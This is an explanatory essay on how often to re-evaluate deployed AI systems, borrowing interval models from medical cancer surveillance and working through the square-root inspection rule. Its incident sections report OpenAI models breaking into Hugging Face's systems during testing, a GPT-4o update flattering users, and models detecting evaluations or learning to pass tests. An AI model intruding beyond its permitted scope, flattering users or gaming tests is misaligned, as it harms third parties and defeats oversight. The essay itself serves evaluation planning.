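# How Often to Re-evaluate Deployed AI Systems: Lessons from Medical Surveillance Schedules

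## What re-evaluation is, and why medicine is a useful comparison

Re-evaluation means testing an AI system again after its release for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weakened safeguards. The need is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Developers commonly test such models before release, and some let outside bodies test them too. Once a model has passed and been released, someone has to decide when to test it again.

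People who monitor deployed AI systems have not agreed on how often to re-evaluate them. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists "How often should we be re-evaluating?" among the questions left open. Participants also wondered whether to re-evaluate on a fixed schedule or in response to events.

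Doctors have faced a very similar problem for decades. When a patient goes home with a clear scan after a cancer operation, someone has to decide when the next scan should be. Medicine has produced mathematical models of the interval between examinations, and randomised trials that compare more testing with less. AI evaluation is much younger, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes it as a new and rapidly evolving science.

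### What there is to test

A deployed AI system has several parts that can change separately. The model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and they determine how it responds to an input. The developer adds standing instructions, which the model receives before each user's message. Tools let the model search the web, run code or act in other software. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. The users are also part of the system, and some use it in ways that nobody at the company foresaw. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, gives only a narrow view of the whole system.

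A passing result therefore applies to one combination of parts at one time. The AI Security Institute calls an independent evaluation a snapshot and lists reasons to repeat it. The developer may connect a new tool, lengthen the text the model can take in at once, or fine-tune the model (train it further for a special purpose). The list also includes cases where someone outside the company publishes a new way around the safeguards or releases better software for running the model on long tasks. The old result may then no longer be true, even though nobody has changed the system.

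Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks because the system changes. That timescale is a judgement about how fast such systems change, not a measured rate. Even so, a change doesn't always require repeating the whole evaluation. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about the model's outputs need fresh evidence once the tested version has changed materially.

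### Evaluation, audit and continuous monitoring

In an evaluation, testers give a model questions or tasks under controlled conditions and score the results. A periodic evaluation repeats this on set dates. The AI Security Institute uses automated question sets and tasks in which a model working alone must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. It also uses red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model, and studies that compare what people achieve with and without AI. The institute reported before February 2025 that its light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results, and that its most thorough tests can take several weeks. These times may have changed, but a schedule still has to allow for the length of each test as well as the gap between tests.

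An audit examines the developer as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues describe an independent auditor who has access to non-public information and checks a company's practices and its safety and security claims against a standard. The auditor may read decision records, interview staff, test the model and check that the tested version is the one customers use. An audit can also reveal problems that no model test would, such as a company skipping its own release procedure.

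In continuous monitoring, software reads a system's live traffic or logs and raises an alert when something goes outside set limits. This covers real use, including uses the testers never imagined. However, a dangerous ability doesn't appear in the logs until somebody uses it, whereas an evaluation can test for it beforehand.

Writers on the subject use these terms in overlapping ways. Rao and colleagues count any measurement after release as monitoring, including evaluations, while Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditing" to mean continuous statistical checks on whether a system stays within its limits. The distinction matters because a company that promises continuous monitoring in the narrow sense has not promised to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities.

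The three activities also suit different speeds of change. Brundage and colleagues would use periodic deep assessment for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring for those that change quickly, such as configuration and user behaviour. They place triggered reviews between the two. A trigger is an event, such as a new release or a serious incident, that starts an evaluation outside the regular schedule.

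### How medicine divides the same work

Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) describes a screening programme as a pathway from invitation through testing and diagnosis to treatment, in which people with a normal result may come back after an agreed time, such as two years. Most people who attend do not have the disease.

Surveillance is the repeated examination of people known to be at risk, to find disease or its return early. Doctors use it to follow up patients after cancer treatment and to monitor people with conditions that can lead to cancer. One such condition is Barrett oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, which doctors inspect at intervals with a camera. The surveillance interval is the time between scheduled examinations. Surveillance intensity covers both how often doctors examine someone and how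 many kinds of test they use.

Once a chronic illness has been diagnosed, doctors keep taking measurements to guide treatment. Glasziou, Irwig and Mant (2005), in *Monitoring in chronic disease*, define monitoring as "periodic measurement that guides the management of a chronic or recurrent condition". They advise short intervals when treatment starts or changes and longer ones once the patient is stable. Diabetes guidelines follow this pattern for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over some months. *A comparative analysis and review of how national guidelines for chronic disease monitoring are made* found recommended intervals of two to six months for patients who were newly diagnosed or off target, and of two months to a year for stable patients.

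A released frontier model seems most like the patient under surveillance. It has passed an examination, but its developer knows of particular risks and worries that one of them will appear or return. A weakness that the developer has measured but cannot remove, such as a safeguard that a known share of attacks still gets past, is more like a chronic illness. Continuous monitoring seems more like a bedside hospital monitor that sounds an alarm.

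Not all medical intervals are well supported. Of the 70 national guidelines in that comparison that gave a frequency for monitoring high blood pressure, HIV or diabetes, only 20 also stated the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. *Flying blind?*, a review of guidelines from Germany, England and Europe, still treats what to monitor, and when, as a substantial question. Bae (2014), in *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening*, points out that South Korea recommends breast screening every two years based on trials in western women, who have about three times the incidence of breast cancer. An interval that suits one group of women may not suit another, so AI companies should not copy intervals from medicine. The reasoning used to set those intervals is worth borrowing, along with the record of where it went wrong.

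### One patient's timeline

An imaginary patient has had an operation for bowel cancer and now has a scan every January. In March of the first year, a new growth begins. This is the onset, the moment a problem begins to exist, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The growth is too small for the scanner to show until September. From then on, a scan could find it. If none did, the growth would cause pain two years later, in September of the third year. Those two years are the detectable window, the period in which a test could find the problem before it causes noticeable harm. Medicine calls the length of this period the sojourn time. *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* (Geurts, Aarts and colleagues, 2022) describes the period as the window of opportunity for screening.

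The scan in January of the second year falls inside the window but misses the growth. Every real test misses some problems, and its sensitivity is the share of problems it finds. The next scan, in January of the third year, finds the growth. The detection delay, which runs from onset until someone responsible knows of the problem, is 22 months. The lead time is eight months, because without the scan the man would have learned of the growth from the pain in September.

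Suppose his scans had been every January and July instead. A scan in July of the second year would have given his doctors another chance to find the growth, and finding it then would have meant a delay of 16 months and a lead time of 14. Each month taken off the delay is added to the lead time. But no schedule can remove the first six months of delay, because the growth is still too small for the scanner to detect. Only a test that detects smaller growths could shorten that part of the delay.

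A faster-growing tumour might have caused pain by December of the first year, and the January scans would then have missed it however good the scanner was. Bae calls a cancer like this an interval cancer, meaning one found after a clear test and before the next is due. Screening programmes count interval cancers because a large number suggests that the interval is too long or the test too weak.

Unlike in the invented case, nobody in real life sees when the window opens, so researchers estimate its average length from screening results. These estimates can differ widely even on the same data. Geurts and colleagues compared several analyses of one French bowel-screening study. One method gave a window of two years and a sensitivity of 75%, while others gave about five years and 50%. Both can fit the data because a test will find many cancers if it is very sensitive or if the cancers stay detectable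 for a long time. Similarly, if re-evaluating a model turns up many faults, the test may be good or the faults may have been there for months.

These terms apply fairly well to AI. Onset might be the day a developer connects a faulty tool, or the day a stranger finds a phrasing that gets past a safeguard. The window closes when the first harm becomes apparent. Delay continues until a responsible person knows about the problem, so evidence sitting unread in a log does not end it.

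### The trade-off

Testing more often shortens the detection delay, but it costs more and produces more false alarms, which are alerts or positive results where there is no real problem. If a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, testing 1,000 healthy people once a year produces about 50 false alarms a year, and testing them twice a year produces about 100. Each one leads to further examination and some worry. SAPEA's *Improving cancer screening in the European Union* (2022), a review by a consortium of European academies, also lists direct injury from tests and follow-up, such as radiation from X-rays or a perforated bowel. Another harm it lists is overdiagnosis, the discovery of a real but slow-growing tumour that would never have troubled the patient.

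A test can also do harm through the decisions that follow it, so a result is useful only if someone knows what to do with it. Glasziou and colleagues cite an audit of blood tests for the heart drug digoxin in a British teaching hospital. The auditors could find no logic behind more than 80% of the requests, and about one result in four led to an inappropriate clinical decision. The audit covered a single hospital more than twenty years before their article appeared, so the figures are weak evidence about practice today.

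Re-evaluating AI systems has different drawbacks. A thorough evaluation takes expert testers weeks, during which they cannot examine anything else. A false alarm may delay a useful release, or lead a developer to tighten a safeguard until the model refuses legitimate requests. Continuous monitoring can also cause alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly, or not at all, as alerts pile up and most prove false. Past some point, extra monitoring can therefore slow the response to real problems.

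*Designing tailored maintenance strategies for systematic reviews and clinical practice guidelines* applies this reasoning to published medical advice instead of patients, because new studies can make the advice wrong. The interval between assessments should be long enough for something new to have developed, but short enough that a problem arising early in it does not cause excessive harm. When the interval ends, the publishers start a new assessment without assuming that the advice is out of date. An AI developer could likewise treat an expired test result as a reason to re-evaluate the system, not as evidence of a fault. The best interval depends on how often problems arise, how much harm each month of delay does and what a test costs. Mathematical models of the interval use these same quantities.

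The trade-off also assumes that finding a problem earlier does some good, which it may not. SAPEA describes lead-time bias, in which a scan brings the diagnosis forward but the patient dies on the same date as they would have without it, so survival counted from diagnosis looks longer. Earlier diagnosis gives doctors an opportunity to help, but only trials can show whether they are able to use it.

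### Where AI differs from a patient

Speed is the most obvious difference. Medical schedules rely heavily on disease growing gradually. The detectable window for bowel cancer is estimated to last years, and the disease does not usually turn into another one between two appointments. But a developer can replace an AI model's weights, instructions or tools overnight, so a fault can go from absent to fully present in a single step.

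Unlike a tumour, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that some models have proved able to detect when they are being evaluated, which raises this suspicion. Developers can also distort results by training on the test material or by offering a specially prepared version. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case of a manufacturer engineering its product to do well on a test. Medicine has only mild forms of this problem, such as blood pressure readings that settle as patients get used to being measured, and its formulas for sensitivity mostly assume that a disease does not change in response to testing.

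The last difference may favour AI. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, but a developer who repairs a central model can repair it for every user at once, including in the many products other companies have built on it. Early detection could therefore be worth far more than in medicine. However, a mistaken repair would spread just as quickly, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that corrections to a live system have to happen too fast for full retraining. Central repairs also don't reach open-weight models, because anyone can download and keep the weights. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called these models "impossible to retract".

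## List what can go wrong after release and how long it stays unseen

A scheduled test can find a fault only if the fault is present on the test date and nobody has noticed it yet. Whoever sets the schedule therefore needs a list of likely problems and, for each one, some idea of how it starts and how long it stays hidden. A sudden fault may do its damage between two tests, whereas the developer has several chances to catch a gradual one. If the developer knows the date a fault started, they can look up what changed that day and work out how long detection took.

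### Changes the developer makes

Many changes to a released product leave the model's weights alone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes that made Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, worse in 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. On 16 April Anthropic changed the standing instructions to limit the length of answers, and coding quality fell.

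Each of these three faults began suddenly, on a date the company could look up but users could not. Because the faults affected different groups at different times, together they looked to users like a vague general decline.

Anthropic reversed the reasoning setting after 34 days, fixed the bug after 15 and removed the length limit after 4. Only part of the 34 days was detection delay, because users complained soon after the change and Anthropic already knew it was giving up a little quality for speed. The bug is a better example of a hidden fault. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers then needed more than a week to find the cause. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found that the limit caused a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran broader tests during the investigation.

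A new tool can change a system just as abruptly, and so can better agent software, which lets a model work through many steps by itself. A developer knows when it added its own tools. But customers and independent programmers also build agent software, and the developer may never hear of a new version.

### Changes in how people use the model

People can learn to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. Better prompting methods probably spread gradually as users copy one another, so it would be hard to say when the system became more capable.

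New attack techniques have a more definite start, the date someone finds a way past a safeguard, but the finder may keep it private. The developer may then know only when the technique became public or first appeared in the logs, and can't measure how much of the detection delay came before that.

New kinds of users and new uses tend to arrive slowly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year before. A model could have passed all its tests in 2024 but been tested little for what people wanted from it in 2025. Vadlamani and colleagues add that users may change their behaviour in response to what the system tells them, so the product itself may cause some of this change.

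### Flaws that were there from the start

Some problems are present in a model from the start but are discovered only later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so such a flaw may go unseen until the model has been used a lot.

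User complaints will not reveal every flaw that a model has at release. When OpenAI had AI models review live conversations, the models found some problems that users had described outright and others that seemed imperceptible to users. A flaw of the second kind could last as long as the model does unless someone looks for it. Once someone finds it, its onset is easy to date, because it began on or before the day of release.

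### If models learned from use

The weights of today's models stay fixed while people use them, so a chatbot that remembers a user's name is looking it up in stored notes. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers what would happen if the weights changed with every conversation, using an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot as an example.

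CodeBot passes its safety tests and goes on sale. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and over six months it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most turn out to have good reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. Nobody has attacked it or released an update. The original evaluation becomes less accurate over time, without any single day on which CodeBot becomes unsafe.

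Testing such a model more often might not be enough, because it could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. The initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model has changed by a set amount since it was tested, though it admits that nobody has a mature way to measure that change. These are thought experiments, and in January 2026 the initiative judged that learning of this kind was still some way off for frontier models. If it arrives, faults will grow gradually, as tumours do, and the medical reasoning about intervals will fit AI better than it does now.

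### GPT-4o, April 2025

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days.

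A test on one fixed day each month would have had about one chance in ten of falling within those three days. OpenAI had a better opportunity to catch the problem before the release, but missed it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

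The cause was also hard to foresee by testing each change separately. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

### Claude, August and September 2025

The faults that degraded Claude's answers lasted longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* identifies them as three bugs in the systems that run the models.

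| Fault | Start | Repair | Days from start to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Began 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September | 30 to 42 |
| Misconfigured servers put stray characters into answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler flaw affecting Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
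| The same flaw, suspected in Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17 or 18 |

These are repair times, so they give only an upper limit for the detection delay. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. The company therefore took three weeks or a little more to recognise the problem with misdirected requests, and it may not have found the cause until early September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, that it had identified the causes, and on 17 September it announced that the incident was over.

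The routing fault began suddenly but at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with such a routine change.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these problems. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an occasional bad step may barely affect the score for a whole task. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic had not been running them continuously on the live servers, where the routing fault was. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms and were unevenly spread among users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind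 of server, and once that happened, their next request was likely to go there too. An average over all requests would have hidden how bad the service was for those users.

The flaw in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, was older than the table suggests. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the model's options, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed a deeper flaw that the workaround had been hiding. That flaw had existed for at least eight months but began to affect users only in late August. Testing Claude's answers in the spring would not have revealed it, though testing that piece of code might have.

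### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released, but the case is relevant to released systems because OpenAI had monitoring in place and still learned of the breach late.

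According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first unauthorised activity was on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after an internal service failed, and resumed the evaluations after making repairs. The unauthorised activity was back by 8 July and reached Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

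When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the evaluation runs. It traced the breach to its models on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

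OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the breach nine days after it began. The alert on 19 July came 11 days after the activity resumed and 68 days after the first sign of it. But if the team that noticed something in late May counts as "someone responsible", the first detection delay was only about two weeks. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the earlier activity or understand its significance. People had seen the evidence, but it did not reach those who could have stopped the tests.

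Gaps in monitoring made this worse. OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has improved the software with hindsight.

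In all three cases, people outside the company (ChatGPT's users, Claude's users and Hugging Face) helped expose the problem. A list of likely problems should therefore include how an outsider's report would reach someone who can act on it.

### How fast new models gain ability

Developers also keep releasing more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time.

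METR released its latest results on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on work that needs judgement. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 196 days over its whole record and 131 days since 2023. A model released a year after another would have a horizon about ten times as long if the doubling time were 3.6 months, but less than four times as long if it were 196 days.

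The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the people whose times METR recorded were more skilled on the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

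Equal multiples of time horizon may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

For someone planning tests, the size of the jump from one model to the next matters as much as the overall trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The increase could have been tiny or enormous, because METR had too few very long tasks to measure the newer model precisely, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

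Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

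All these figures compare one model with another, so a developer can't use the 3.6-month doubling time for horizons to estimate how quickly an unchanged model becomes dangerous. Better tools and prompts may make such a model more capable in practice, but METR's trend does not measure that.

Attackers may use newer models to look for ways around an old model's safeguards, and developers can use them to find old faults. When Anthropic later gave two models the code that had made Claude Code forgetful, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A better test can reveal an old flaw, much as a better scanner can show a smaller growth.

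### Likely rates and windows

The published cases allow a rough count of only one kind of problem, changes that make answers worse. Anthropic's two accounts describe six such changes to Claude between August 2025 and April 2026, or about eight a year. This is a minimum, because it includes only changes that Anthropic noticed and chose to describe. It also doesn't show how often updates weaken safeguards, because all six changes concerned the quality of answers.

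There is even less evidence about flaws that come from training. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. At least three developers have therefore had this kind of problem, but that is not enough to estimate a rate.

The windows are just as uncertain. The sycophantic GPT-4o had almost no window after release, because it could harm people from the first conversation. In the Hugging Face case, 60 days passed between the first unauthorised activity and the breach. Published delays are also likely to be too short on average, because they leave out problems that nobody has found yet.

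| Problem | How it starts | Likely rate | Detectable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update or configuration | Suddenly; the developer can date it | At least eight a year at one large developer (from Anthropic's accounts) | Almost none to about three weeks (from the GPT-4o and Claude cases) |
| New tool or agent software | Suddenly; outsiders' changes may have no date the developer knows | Several a year (guess) | Days to weeks (guess) |
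| Better prompting methods | Gradually; no clear date | Continuous, in small steps (guess) | Months (guess) |
| New attack technique | Suddenly; the date of discovery is often private | One or more a month (guess) | Hours to weeks (guess) |
| New kinds of user | Gradually; no clear date | One important shift a year (guess) | Months (guess) |
| Flaw present from the start | At release or earlier; easy to date afterwards | Some in every model (guess) | 60 days in the Hugging Face case; elsewhere, weeks to years (guess) |
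| Drift in a model that learns from use | Gradually; no clear date | Continuous, if developers release such models (guess) | Weeks to months (guess) |

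## Calculate an interval from the rate of problems, the harm of delay and the cost of testing

A developer can calculate an interval even if the rates in a list of likely problems are rough. The simplest calculation needs three numbers: how often problems begin, how much harm they do while undetected, and what a test costs. Engineers developed it for equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a hospital's standby generator, which may be broken for months before a power cut reveals the fault.

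### The square-root rule

Suppose a developer tests a system every T years and each test costs c, so testing costs c/T a year. New problems begin at an average rate of λ a year, and each does harm worth d for every year it goes undetected.

A problem is equally likely to begin on any day between two tests. If it begins just after a test, it stays hidden for almost the whole interval, and if it begins just before one, it stays hidden for hardly any time. The average delay is therefore half the interval, or T/2, and the expected harm is λ × d × T/2 a year. Together:

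yearly cost = c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval makes testing cheaper and increases the harm. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + λd/2 = 0

Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/λd)

At this interval, the developer spends exactly as much on testing as it expects undetected problems to cost. The price of repairs doesn't affect the interval if a repair costs the same whenever the developer makes it.

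For example, if a test costs $0.5 million, a serious problem occurs once every two years (λ = 0.5) and an undetected problem causes $50 million of harm a year, the best interval is √(2 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 50)) = √0.04 = 0.2 years, or 73 days.

| Interval | Testing per year | Expected harm per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $6.00m | $1.04m | $7.04m |
| 73 days | $2.50m | $2.50m | $5.00m |
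| 6 months | $1.00m | $6.25m | $7.25m |
| 1 year | $0.50m | $12.50m | $13.00m |

The rate of problems and the harm of delay in the example are invented, but the cost of the test is realistic. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit and estimate the price of each, with what they call very high uncertainty. The lightest takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels, which nobody can yet carry out in full, could cost several million dollars a year because the auditors would have continuous access. At $1 million a test, the best interval in the example rises to 103 days. An audit that takes months could hardly be finished before the next one was due, so the length of the audit would determine the schedule.

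If test results take three weeks to arrive, every problem lasts three weeks longer, whatever the interval between tests. In the example, this delay also adds about $1.4 million a year. Getting results one week sooner would save almost as much each year as one test costs.

Anyone judging somebody else's schedule can also use the formula in reverse, to find the value of λd that the schedule implies. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing governance in depth once or twice a year. A company that pays $1 million for a yearly audit is acting as though λd were $2 million a year. That would be right if, for example, a governance failure began every five years and did $10 million of harm for each year it continued. Someone who thinks such failures are more common or more harmful has a reason to ask for more frequent audits.

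### Where the rule comes from

Barlow and colleagues worked out optimum inspection schedules for machines in the 1960s. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the engineering textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, summarises their results and derives the square-root rule as an approximation. The chapter also gives an exact equation for equipment that fails at a constant average rate:

e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/d

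With the figures above, the exact answer is 72 days instead of 73. The approximation is good whenever problems are rare compared with tests. According to the chapter, the rule has the same form as a classical formula for ordering stock, in which a business balances the cost of each order against the cost of holding goods.

Kirch and Klein (1974) applied this kind of reasoning to medicine in *Surveillance Schedules for Medical Examinations*. They modelled a disease whose incidence changes with age, using breast cancer as their example. The derivation above shows that the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the incidence, but their abstract gives it as "proportional to the square root". Taken literally, that rule would make women at higher risk wait longer between examinations, and an evaluator who copied it would test the riskiest AI systems least often. The wording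 is almost certainly a slip, perhaps because the number of examinations per year does rise with the square root of the incidence.

### How the answer changes with the inputs

Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than the problem rate or the harm does. If problems become four times as common, with λ rising from 0.5 to 2 a year, the best interval only halves, from 73 days to 36 or 37. It also halves if the harm quadruples.

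Moderate errors in the inputs are therefore tolerable. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%. A developer who gets λ wrong by a factor of four will choose an interval that is wrong by a factor of two, which leads to that 25% increase.

Problems rarely begin at a constant rate. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* replaces the fixed interval with a number of tests per year that can vary over time. In the notation used here, the best number at any moment is √(λd/2c), where λ is the rate of problems at that moment. If problems are four times as likely in the three months after a major update, the developer should test twice as often during those months.

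Machines that wear out need more frequent checks as they age. In an example from *Inspection Policies*, the best schedule leaves 206 units of time before the first check and only 69 between the fourth and fifth. A deployed AI model probably needs roughly the opposite schedule, because faulty updates do their damage soon after they arrive. Parmigiani (1997), in *Timing medical examinations via intensity functions*, developed a similar approach for patients, with explicit rules for when to return after an examination, based on age and risk factors. For AI, the corresponding factors might include how recently the developer changed the system and how many tools it can use.

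### Tests that miss problems or raise false alarms

So far every test has been perfect. Suppose instead that each test finds an existing problem with probability s, its sensitivity, regardless of what earlier tests found. It then takes an average of 1/s tests to find a problem. The wait for the first test is T/2 on average, and each further test adds a whole interval:

average delay = T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

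Putting this delay into the yearly cost and again setting the slope to zero gives:

T = √(c / (λd(1/s − 1/2)))

If the test finds only half of all problems, the best interval in the example falls from 73 days to 42. Even with the extra testing, the average problem lasts 63 days instead of 37, and the total cost rises from $5 million to about $8.7 million a year.

False alarms, by contrast, lengthen the best interval. Suppose the test has perfect sensitivity but a 10% chance of a false alarm, and each false alarm costs $5 million in investigation and delayed releases. This adds $0.5 million to the expected cost of every test, which doubles c and makes the best interval 103 days. (The added cost is slightly overstated, because a test can't raise a false alarm when there is a real problem.) If the developer could cut the false-alarm rate to 2%, perhaps by confirming each positive result before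 acting on it, the best interval would be 80 days and the savings about $1.6 million a year. With 50% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, the best interval is about 60 days.

Ozekici and Pliska (1991), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, use a more realistic model that includes both false positives and false negatives. Their system deteriorates and may fail catastrophically. A true positive leads to a corrective action, which lowers the chance of failure. The model assigns separate costs to inspections, false positives, corrective action and failure. They find the best schedule by dynamic programming, which breaks a long series of decisions into smaller ones, and apply it to breast cancer and to itching around the navel after surgery. Their model suits the worst AI risks better than the square-root rule does, because tests for those risks are meant to prevent a catastrophe rather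 than end a steady loss. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* adds tests that take time to perform, as AI evaluations do.

The simple formula is still useful for choosing between tests. At the best interval, the yearly cost is 2√(λd × c(1/s − 1/2)), so the test with the lower value of c(1/s − 1/2) is better. This value is 0.75 for a $0.5 million test that finds half of all problems and 0.5 for a $1 million test that finds all of them, so the more expensive test is better value.

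An automated test that costs $20,000 and finds only 10% of problems has a value of 0.19, the lowest so far. According to the formula, the developer should run it about every three days, at a total yearly cost of $4.4 million, which is less than the total with a perfect $0.5 million test. This result is doubtful because it depends on each run having a fresh chance of finding a problem that all the earlier runs missed.

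### When repeating a test does not help

In medicine, a second examination often has a new chance of finding what the first missed, because the tumour may have grown or a different doctor may look at the scan. An AI developer who runs the same fixed set of questions on the same model will mostly get the same answers. If none of the questions tests for a particular flaw, repeating them will not reveal it. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy in April 2025, so running its launch evaluations every day would not have measured it.

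This can reverse the advice about intervals. Suppose again that a test finds half of all problems, but now it always finds one half and never the other. Testing more often helps only with the half it can find, so the useful value of λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the best interval is 103 days, compared with 42 days when the misses were random. The other half does the same harm on any schedule. If those problems take a year to be discovered some other way, they cost $12.5 million a year, far more than any change of interval could save. The developer would do better to spend its money on a different kind of test.

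Most real tests lie between these cases. To find out where a test lies, a developer could collect flaws that users or outside researchers found and run the test several times on the affected versions. If the test detects each flaw on some runs but not others, the misses are largely random and repetition helps. If it detects some flaws every time and others never, it has blind spots.

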